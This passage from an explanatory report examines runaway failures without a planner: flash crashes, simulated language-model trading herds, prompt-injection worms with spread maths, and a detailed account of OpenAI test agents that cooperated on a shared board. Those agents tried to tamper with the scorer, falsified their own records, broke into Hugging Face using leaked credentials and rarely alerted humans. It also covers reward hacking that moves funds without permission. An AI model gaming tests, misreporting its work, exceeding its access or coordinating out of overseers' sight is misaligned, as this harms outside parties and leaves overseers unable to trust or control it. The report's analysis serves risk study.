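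Knight's losses had a limit, because a firm that runs out of money can no longer trade. A larger firm could have done more damage, but the same kind of fault would be far more worrying outside trading. For example, a program with a broken counter that repeatedly opened a chemical valve might do irreversible harm within seconds.

The cloud outages were too short to cause a catastrophe. Hospitals can manage without email for a day, and many essential services have backup power or paper procedures. They would have more trouble if several providers failed for weeks. AWS switched off its DNS automation worldwide after the outage, which suggests that other regions had the same defect. A common cause of delay, such as a faulty update, might have triggered it in several regions at once.

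Recovery could also take much longer if the tools for repairing a system depend on that system. During the outage, AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before it could make further progress. After its failures in 2025, Cloudflare resolved in *Code Orange* (2025) to remove circular dependencies from its emergency procedures so that staff could reach every system during an incident. Such a dependency can keep people out of a system as effectively as a planner would, at least for a while. A planner could do more, such as damaging the backups too, but even a temporary outage of electricity or water could kill people if it lasted long enough.

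### What ended them

In the E-mini market, a pause in trading probably ended the fall. Prices began to recover immediately afterwards, although the fund was still selling. This is good evidence but not proof, because buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices. The pause could also only work if people and firms were willing to buy. People played a larger part in the share market, first by deciding to trade again and later by cancelling the worst trades.

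Knight had no suitable way to interrupt its system, and its staff made the problem worse before they stopped it. AWS relied on engineers to improvise a recovery, partly by turning off automatic systems. FAA officials could choose a safe state because aircraft on the ground can wait. A power grid or an intensive care unit can't safely stop everything, so a similar fault there would leave people with fewer options.

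Luck mattered most in what the failures could affect, though engineers' caution also played a part. Knight's router was connected to nothing more dangerous than a stock exchange, and most of the organisations that lost Microsoft email could manage without it for a day. Engineers usually put more safeguards around a reactor or an aircraft than around an email server, because they know a failure there would do more harm. These recoveries are less reassuring if that caution doesn't keep up as organisations connect more of their essential systems to the same few providers.

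## Simulated crashes with language models making the trades

The programs behind the 2010 crash followed fairly simple rules. Brokers now let customers hand trading decisions to language models, which can read the news as well as prices. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. There is little direct evidence of how these agents would behave together in a crisis. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, says only that flash crashes among them are "mechanistically plausible". Most of what researchers know comes from simulated markets.

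Wang and Saxena ran the most detailed of these experiments. They first recorded how three language models traded a single shareholding, then filled a simulated market with up to 800 agents that bought and sold with the same probabilities as those models.

### How the three models traded

The models were gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini from here on). Each model received 108 market snapshots, three times over, and had to answer "buy", "sell" or "hold" with a number of shares. Every snapshot described an investor with 300 shares in one of three large companies. The share price had moved by between −6% and +6% in the past five minutes, and the investor had either just bought the shares or was 3% down on them. Half the snapshots also contained a headline, an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

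DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding. The models differed more when they had only prices to go on. Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the investor was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in that position too, but it often bought after a fall if the shares were new.

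The researchers also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything on a version of the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000. But Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 cases when shown a false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House or a fake 2023 report of one at the Pentagon, usually because the reports were unconfirmed. Gemini sold on the tweet only 28% of the time, but this rose to 96% when the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", so it had probably recognised a famous hoax rather than doubted the claim.

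### Crashes with and without an attacker

The simulated market runs for an hour and has one stock, worth $100 a share. Ordinary investors buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, which is about how long a popular open-source trading agent took to make a decision in the researchers' tests. The agents don't all decide at the same moment. Wang and Saxena call a price fall of 5% or more a flash crash.

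Without agents, the fake headline lowers the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it causes a flash crash in 2% of runs, which rises to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashes with any of the three models. In a typical run with 400 agents, the price falls to about $91 and recovers within minutes.

In a second set of runs, with no headline or attacker, a large investor starts the crash by selling 220,000 shares in five minutes. This lowers the price by 9.2% with no agents present, by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and by 23.7% with 800. Gemini agents make this crash only slightly worse, and Luna agents leave it unchanged because they ignore price movements.

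DeepSeek agents can also cause a crash when the market would otherwise have absorbed the fall. On its own, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, but with 300 DeepSeek agents it causes a flash crash in 94% of runs. This result is less certain than the others because each probability in the table comes from only nine answers. Resampling the answers gave crash rates from 40% to 100% for the 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% for 800 Gemini agents.

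The two crashes are amplified in different ways. The outside crash involves a feedback loop, in which DeepSeek agents sell because the price has fallen and so make it fall further. By the earlier formula for repeated reactions, s/(1 − g), an increase from 9.2% to 17.3% corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.47, though only roughly, since an agent that has sold its shares has nothing left to sell. The headline crash needs no loop. Luna agents cause it too, even though they ignore one another's sales, because hundreds of copies make the same mistake within four minutes.

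### Why so few shares are enough

Two hundred agents together hold 60,000 shares, half as many as the investor whose ten-minute sale lowered the price by only 2.6%. The agents lower the price more because they sell faster and in larger pieces.

In this market, the ordinary investors buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. If others sell x shares a second, the price should settle where the two balance:

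fall in dollars = x / 80

The ten-minute sale comes to 200 shares a second, so the predicted fall is $2.50. The larger sale comes to 733 shares a second, so the predicted fall is $9.17. Both predictions are very close to the simulated results.

In most runs with 200 agents, the price fell by more than $5. About 187 of the agents see the headline and sell 56,000 shares in 240 seconds, or 233 a second, which should lower the price by only about $2.90. The price probably fell further because the agents' orders arrive unevenly and each is for a whole holding. A single order for 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents on a calm day and by up to 60 cents once the market has become volatile, so a few orders close together can lower it by several dollars before anyone buys.

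The results of two other tests fit this explanation. Two hundred agents never cause a crash when each splits its sale into four equal orders over the cycle, or when the market doesn't become thinner as prices become more volatile. Four hundred agents still cause a crash in both tests, because they sell fast enough on average to lower the price by $5.80 even if the orders arrive smoothly.

### Which safeguards worked

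The researchers added several controls to the market, including the five-minute exchange pause introduced after 2010. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Ten-minute sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
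| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange never paused trading in the headline runs. The agents spread their sales over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the limit for a pause fell along with the price.

The automatic freeze works better because it responds to an unusually sharp fall within a single minute. It blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes without waiting for a language model to respond. The hard limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full holding. They prevent the feedback loop but are less effective against selling set off by the headline, since most agents sell before they have lost anything.

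The stop-loss rule described earlier, which sells the shares at the same 3% threshold, makes crashes far worse. Even with the automatic freeze, all 150 outside crashes ended in a collapse, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze.

Requiring agents to confirm news with a second source fully protects against the fake headline only if that source is independent. If another outlet copies the story and a quarter of the 800 agents accept the copy as confirmation, the market crashes in at least 80% of runs.

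The freeze also stopped agents when nothing was wrong, an average of 0.6 times an hour for 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for Gemini agents. But it did not trap investors when bad news was true. When the share really lost 8% of its value, unrestrained agents pushed the price at least 9.6% below the share's new value, and their investors would have done better to hold.

None of the 15 academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that works without the language model, and none of the seven with published code enforces a loss limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that can't place real orders, so a broker could add the missing controls. But ordinary broker limits are designed to catch orders that are too large or that a customer can't afford. They would probably let a customer sell 300 shares he owns, even if thousands of other customers were selling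 at the same moment.

### How far the result carries

The fake headline can still cause a flash crash when the agents differ. When each of the three models supplies a third of the agents, the market crashes 92% of the time with 200 agents and every time with 400. When DeepSeek agents are given five different personas, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, 200 of them crash the market in only 4% of runs, because the buy-and-hold and value investors keep their shares, but 400 still crash it every time. Luna agents without personas never made the outside crash worse, but a group with mixed personas did, because its momentum traders sell when prices fall.

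The timing of decisions makes more difference. If each agent has its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crash the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still do so in 97%. Real investors' agents will not decide on a shared schedule, so 13% may be the more realistic figure for 400 agents.

The number of agents needed for a crash rises roughly in proportion to the market's depth. A market five times as deep crashes every time with 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to hold the same share and make decisions the way one model does. Few shares outside the largest companies are likely to be so widely held, and shares in the largest companies trade in far deeper markets than this one.

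The simulation's main limitation is that it assumes the price will recover. The share is always worth $100, and the ordinary investors always know this and never run out of money. There is only one kind of share, so a fall cannot force anyone to sell something else, and no bank can fail. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about how a crash might start and grow, but none about whether it could cause lasting harm. The agents are also much simpler than commercial ones, which may check their sources or trade in smaller amounts.

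### When agreement helps

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found that language-model traders can also make market prices more accurate. Their simulated share had a true value that jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The price followed these changes more closely as the researchers replaced random traders with language models. The models had access to the true value and traded towards it.

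The researchers then showed every agent eight comments a round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Every order had moved the price in the right direction without the misleading comments, but only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did with them. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether they would follow instructions. The test used only three runs for each condition.

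In a separate experiment, Ross and colleagues measured how much models have in common. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each order that simply responded to the gap between price and value. If the remaining parts are independent, they tend to cancel out in a large group. If they have an average correlation ρ and each has variance σ², the variance of the average over N models is

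(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term disappears as N grows. Here σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would be about as diverse as two independent ones.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, and having the same developer made no clear difference. If this holds generally, buying models from several companies would offer less protection than one might expect, and the problem would grow as models improved. But the finding comes from 21 pairs of seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations.

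### What central banks have said

In April 2026 the Bank of England told lawmakers that it was testing whether AI agents might "herd", or all trade in the same direction, and so worsen a sell-off. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach.

Breeden (2026) gave the speech *Agents of change* in June as the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. She warned that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress, especially if their objectives drifted from the ones people had given them. She also asked whether markets might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for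 lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. Wang and Saxena cite the speech as a warning that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, which is less cautious than her own wording.

The simulations suggest that the details of such a switch would matter a great deal, since the existing pause missed every headline crash. The Bank for International Settlements is building its own simulation, *Project Logos* (2026), with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will compare language-model portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules, which should help show how much of the herding is new.

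### Do the agents' goals explain the crash?

Most of the agents in Wang and Saxena's market have no goals. Each is a table that gives the probability of buying or selling in each market state. It would keep selling on bad news even if that always lost its investor money, so it fails the causal test for an agent, as a thermostat does.

In another version, Luna itself made each decision during the ten minutes after the headline, using the prices that its earlier sales had produced. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, as often as with the table, which has no goal. Any goal Luna may have had was therefore not needed to produce crashes at that rate.

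The model whose answers the table copies might have been trying to protect the investor's savings. That would explain why the agents sell, but not the crash, which hurts the same investors. In the outside crash, 400 DeepSeek agents sold about two-thirds of their shares at least 5% below value and left their owners 6.9% worse off than if they had held on. A useful further experiment would be to tell the model that hundreds of similar agents were about to sell. If it changed its order to get the investor a better result, that would be evidence of a goal, though not of a plan to crash the market.

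A person could plan the headline crash by betting against the share, posting the fake report and letting other people's agents do the selling. But the agents also overreacted to true news, and they deepened the outside crash without any attacker. In those runs the crash was a small-scale agentless disaster, and it was strictly agentless where tables made the decisions.

Giving the agents better foresight might not calm the market. In the simulation, an agent that understood the situation would hold its shares, because the price always returns to $100. In a real market, it couldn't be sure the price would recover, and if it expected the others to sell, its best move might be to sell first. Speed is already a problem in the simulation, where the outside crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9% when DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four.

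## Feedback loops among deployed language-model agents

The agents in the simulated market affected one another only through the share price. Most deployed language-model agents also read and write text, so they can pass on instructions, plans and mistaken beliefs.

Wang and Saxena describe a pattern common to language-model agents in every field. An agent reads its inputs, decides what to do, acts, and leaves output in an environment that other agents and people read. A feedback loop forms when the effects of that output reach the agent that produced it or others like it. Suppose a coding agent writes in a project's notes that a security check is unnecessary. A second agent reads the note and removes the check. The first agent later finds the check missing and takes this as confirmation of its note. The two agents have never exchanged a message, and their owners may not know that they are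 connected.

Testing each agent alone could easily miss feedback loops between agents. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its separate parts, because it arises from their interaction. They warn that a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid could cause a widespread blackout, but this example is hypothetical, and the evidence for loops among language-model agents comes from smaller cases. Depending on the loop, each pass may return the result of an earlier attempt, an instruction to copy, or a belief or task that agents take up from one another.

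### Refining an output towards a proxy

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, such as the number of replies to a post. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a language model wrote posts for Twitter, using its earlier posts and how they had done to write the next ones. Over the rounds, the posts became more engaging and, without anyone asking for it, more toxic.

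Pan and colleagues called this drift in-context reward hacking. The model's parameters never changed, so the drift came entirely from the material in its context. They found a related problem in agents that use tools. An agent paying a bill, for example, might get an error because the account is short of money, then look for another way to pay and move funds from another account without permission.

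These experiments used models that are now well out of date. A better model might detect and avoid the toxicity, or it might learn faster what attracts replies. In either case, any harm is a side effect of adapting posts to get engagement. The model may therefore have a goal, but it would presumably have become more polite if politeness had attracted more replies.

### Copying instructions from one agent to another

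Language models can't reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read. An outsider can therefore plant an instruction in a document or web page and wait for an agent to open it. Wang and Saxena report that this attack, called indirect prompt injection, still works against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations. If the planted text also includes an instruction to pass it on, it can spread like a computer worm. Wang and Saxena cite experiments in which self-copying prompts spread through AI email assistants and groups of cooperating agents.

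Whether an outbreak can take off depends on the reproduction number, as it does for a disease. In the simplest branching model,

R = n × p

where n is the number of agents that read what a compromised agent writes, and p is the chance that a reader obeys the instruction and passes it on. R is above 1 whenever p is greater than 1/n. With ten readers, the instruction has to work on more than one reader in ten. With 100 readers, one in a hundred is the threshold.

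Using published success rates for planted instructions, Wang and Saxena estimate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak by writing to a channel with ten readers. They estimate that this could happen even if all ten ran the frontier model that best resisted such instructions in LivePI, a published set of tests. In the simple model of spread, this means that even the most resistant language model follows planted instructions more than a tenth of the time.

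As with a disease, the chain can still die out by chance. If p is 15% and there are ten readers, R is 1.5, and the probability q of extinction satisfies

q = (1 − p + pq)¹⁰

The solution is about 0.37, so a single compromised agent starts an outbreak about 63% of the time.

The estimate also depends on which agents read each message. If every agent reads and writes to the same channel, the first message reaches all ten and leaves no others to infect. The instruction can keep spreading only if some agents belong to several channels and carry it from one to the next. A success rate can also overstate p, because an agent may obey a planted instruction without passing it on. If only half of the agents that obey also pass it on, the number of readers needed for growth doubles.

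Agents may not respond independently. Ten copies of one model are likely to be fooled by the same wording, so an instruction may work on nearly all of them or on hardly any. An attacker who can test wordings first will use one that works, so the average success rate is a poor guide to the worst case.

Wang and Saxena recommend limiting how many agents one message can reach and adding circuit breakers to the channel. In the simple model, halving the number of readers halves R, no matter how persuasive the message is.

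Somebody has to write a self-copying prompt, so a person would usually be responsible for an outbreak. But agents can also acquire unsafe behavior that nobody planted. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks making both harmless and hostile requests to agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. The eleven cases they describe include unsafe practices that spread from agent to agent, runaway use of computing resources and the partial takeover of a system. The study was exploratory and the researchers were looking for failures, so it shows that such failures can happen on realistic systems but not how often they do.

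### Reinforcing a shared belief or task

An agent can also mistake its own claim for independent evidence when a second agent repeats it. In *Agents of Chaos*, several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. Any agent that relied on such a report would form a false belief and might pass it on.

The same process happens in markets when people buy because others are buying. Wang and Saxena cite research in which language-model traders formed price bubbles on a simulated social network. But the most detailed record of agents reinforcing one another's beliefs and tasks comes from real systems, in a security test that went wrong in July 2026.

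### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

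Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness did not allow a break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI let outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examine its records for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Late on 8 July, one that named itself PHASEONE10841 left a request for help in an internal service that the agents shared. Other agents found the message and replied, and the service became an improvised message board.

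After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The number of agents had doubled about every half-hour on average. Over the next three hours, the number grew by less than half, to 76. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent read files on one of the company's servers. Another agent did the same and posted instructions. The share of agents taking part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

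That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine. According to OpenAI, the agents went from that machine to administrator-level access in several groups of Hugging Face's computers in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

### Days of work on a check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the flag for any task. Submitting those flags would have given them perfect scores. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check the record of each agent's work and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

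Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past it. Some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones. Others tried to tamper with the scorer or the records of their own work. Agents on the board developed a vocabulary for the problem. They called an agent that had seen its flag too early "poisoned" and warned newcomers not to look.

The false belief lasted because the agents received little evidence that could correct it. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent that submitted the flag and passed could not tell the others. Some agents left scripts to send a message automatically once the scorer started. The most successful script that METR traced revealed only the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

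The agents did better with questions they could test. For example, when their working environments sometimes restarted without warning, several suspected a shortage of memory, but they dropped the idea after others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. When one agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts and it didn't come, others quickly pointed this out. Having more agents therefore helped to correct errors when there was evidence to check them against. There was almost no such evidence about the scorer, so having more agents led to more work based on the same mistake.

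### What METR concluded about motive

The attack on Hugging Face resulted from the same mistake. Agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs there that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR concluded that this seemed to be the main motive, ahead of stealing answers. The investigators used AI tools to label the motives that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

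| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Earlier accounts gave a simpler explanation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. METR's tools classified the scorer as the primary motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or records as the primary motive for roughly 30%.

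These figures are rough. The records were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of them. They did not have time to check the labels carefully. At least 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of their own records, apparently as experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, but METR stands by its conclusions.

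### How people found it and stopped it

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on the 13th and disclosed the break-in three days later, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI.

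OpenAI received an alert on 19 July about unusual activity on its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When they contacted Hugging Face, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. More than 11 days after the first request for help, OpenAI stopped the test, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

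Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Agents had built a similar message board during training in May, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed.

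OpenAI then replaced the service, erasing the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents were leaving messages for one another again within about 20 hours of the first restarted runs in METR's data.

Erasing the board had not changed the model. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and later found that some had also learned to use improvised channels when that tool was unavailable, a habit that training had rewarded. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. There was therefore also a slower feedback loop, in which rewarded behaviour became more likely in later agents.

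The agents also left behind keys and code. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found these and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. This did not require any prior contact between the two groups of agents.

### Was there a planner?

The agents broke into Hugging Face on purpose, as a step in their plans to pass the test. Many of them noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task, and they changed methods when one failed. The break-in was therefore not an agentless disaster in the terms used here, though it is less clear whether any of the agents directed the others.

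For a time, one agent came close to directing the others. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor divided up the work of deceiving the scorer and recruited other agents to manage parts of it. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 agents METR chose at random had received work that traced back to it.

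The successor was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. PHASEONE10841 seems to have started the original search for credentials, and other agents took charge once the attack was under way. Only a quarter of the agents in METR's sample gave an assignment as a reason for joining. Activity fell when the main coordinators stopped on 12 July, but many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered. A different agent became an important coordinator the next day. This resembles what Critch calls an agent-agnostic process, in which the roles persist while the agents filling them change.

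A shared objective explains more. Nearly all the agents in the sample aimed to learn about the scorer, and most agents on the board had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Copies of one model in the same situation can have the same idea without a leader. For example, at least two agents independently invented a personal mailbox on the board.

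However, the agents were not only trying to maximise their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run early, but agreed when others urged it to, reasoning that its own chances of success might already be close to zero. The training in teamwork may explain this, but METR did not investigate that possibility, which was outside the scope of its inquiry.

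There is also good evidence of imitation. Nobody used the first mailbox, but a few hours later another agent created its own and told others how to leave messages in it. When a third mailbox appeared, another agent copied the pattern within about seven minutes. Some agents cited others' behaviour as a reason for joining the attack itself. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

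It is harder to say how much of the rush on 11 July was imitation. The agents learned at almost the same moment that the attack worked and that others were joining, and either fact could have persuaded them to join. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing new agents the discovery without the messages from those already taking part. If nearly as many joined, the discovery would be a better explanation than imitation.

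The shared objective probably set the direction of the work, and the board let each discovery reach hundreds of agents that would otherwise have worked alone.

Members of the board could also restrain one another. One agent was considering emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but first asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. A few agents limited their actions for ethical reasons, and at least one refused to take part. But such objections rarely stopped anything. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

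### How far such loops could go

The break-in shows that a loop among agents can cross from one company's systems into another's and survive a first attempt to remove it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other related incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping test environments to cheat on tasks.

Even so, METR found no sign that the agents had achieved their aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July. They also interfered with one another. One asked for objections to a risky proposal but allowed only about 40 seconds for replies. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and set off an action that nobody wanted, after which some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

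The agents were also working under unusual conditions, with impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and, in some cases, enough budget to run for days. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that a model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers use. A separate review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

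A reduction of that size could stop a loop. If each participant had been drawing in five others, a 100-fold drop would leave one new participant for every 20 existing ones. But R would not change if each message also reached 100 times as many agents. OpenAI's measurement of how often a model breaks into systems also may not be a good guide to how often it would join hundreds of others that had already done so.

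To cause a catastrophe, a loop would also have to reach something people need to live and continue after people noticed it. The agents in July reached computers and data. They depended on machines OpenAI controlled, so the company could end their runs once it understood what was happening. No single operator could switch off a similar loop among agents belonging to thousands of owners, and each owner might see only one agent doing slightly odd work.

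## Optimisation that runs away without a plan

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were at least trying to pass a test. But a process that keeps whatever scores higher and discards the rest can reach an extreme result even when no part of it is trying to do anything.

In its simplest form, optimisation is a loop in which a program makes a change, scores the result, keeps the change if the score has risen, and repeats. The program doesn't need a model of the world, and it won't resist if someone ends the loop. But it has no score at which it stops, so it raises the score as far as it can in the computing time available.

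### When the score and the aim part company

Suppose a program searches for a recipe to purify a town's water. It generates recipes at random, tests each one and keeps the one with the best sensor reading. For nearly all recipes, the reading matches the real benefit and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. But one recipe in a thousand coats the sensor with a film. The sensor then reads 100, although the recipe has made the water harmful and its real benefit is −50.

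If the program tries n recipes, the average real benefit of the one it keeps is

0.999ⁿ × 10n/(n + 1) − 50(1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The first term covers searches that never come across a sensor-coating recipe, and the second covers searches that do.

| Recipes tried | Chance of finding one that coats the sensor | Average reading | Average real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 10.0 | 8.5 |
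| 100 | 10% | 18.5 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 66.9 | −27.9 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 100.0 | −50.0 |

The real benefit rises until the program has tried about a dozen recipes, then falls, while the sensor reading improves steadily. The program has no plan to fool the sensor. It follows the same rule in every row of the table, and only the number of recipes it tries changes. Much the same happened with the Twitter posts, which became more toxic as a language model refined them for engagement.

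*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a milder version of the problem. Researchers trained a language model to write summaries that human labellers would prefer. The labellers chose its summaries over human-written ones 84% of the time for news articles and 96% of the time for Reddit posts. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit.

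Copying did keep the summaries accurate. In a small check, the researchers found that 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 20 of 30 from a model that had also learned from human examples and paraphrased more. Accuracy doesn't explain why the labellers preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. The researchers suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying because that was quick.

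### A reward with the wrong sign

The same paper describes a much worse divergence. In another experiment, the researchers wanted a model to continue passages of text in a positive tone. They meant the training to maximise

reward − β × drift

Here the reward is a prediction of how highly people would rate the text, drift measures how far the model has moved from ordinary language, and β sets the cost of drifting. A change to the code then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug flipped the sign of the drift penalty as well, and the training in effect maximised

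−reward − β × drift

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

The labellers saw the output throughout and could tell that something was wrong, but they could only give low ratings, which now rewarded the model. The researchers suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. An automatic rule could also have worked, such as halting the run if ratings fell below their starting level.

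This was a runaway without a planner, but it ended when the training run stopped on schedule, and the model could only produce text. Of the five requirements for a fast catastrophe, it had a trigger and amplification but almost no reach, and the researchers could discard the model. The bug is more worrying as evidence of how close the best and worst results can be. A system that reliably avoids something has to be able to recognise it, so a single sign error can make the system pursue it instead.

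### A question-answering system that returns a program

The bug depended on a mistake in the score. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a post by Veedrac on the forum LessWrong, argues that strong optimisation can be dangerous even when the system does what its makers trained it to do.

The post tells a story about a very capable language model that only answers questions. It has no wants, no memory between answers, and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it returns a few lines of code. The code prompts the model for a list of ideas, then for a program to carry out each one, and runs those programs.

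Veedrac then imagines what might happen if the owner ran it. One copy of the model detects that the programs are badly coordinated and suggests a way to keep track of time. Others rewrite the parent program so that it can improve itself. The programs spread to other machines using a command found in the owner's records. One branch starts storing its results in a database, becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The model is no smarter than before, but the structure around it now pursues paperclips relentlessly. Veedrac attributes the danger to "optimality", the model's general ability to find things that work, including agents.

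The argument has several steps, and they are not equally strong.

A good answer to an open-ended request can be a program that takes actions. This is easy to accept because such a program is a crude version of an ordinary language-model agent. To write one, the model only needs to have learned that such programs exist and are useful.

Next, somebody has to run the code. In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the owner doesn't, and nothing happens. Veedrac concedes that this is a point in favour of systems that aren't agents, since an intelligent agent that wanted its code to run would be harder to refuse. But the protection is weaker than it sounds, because many products now run a model's code automatically. One commenter pointed out that hobbyists had already connected GPT-3 to the command line.

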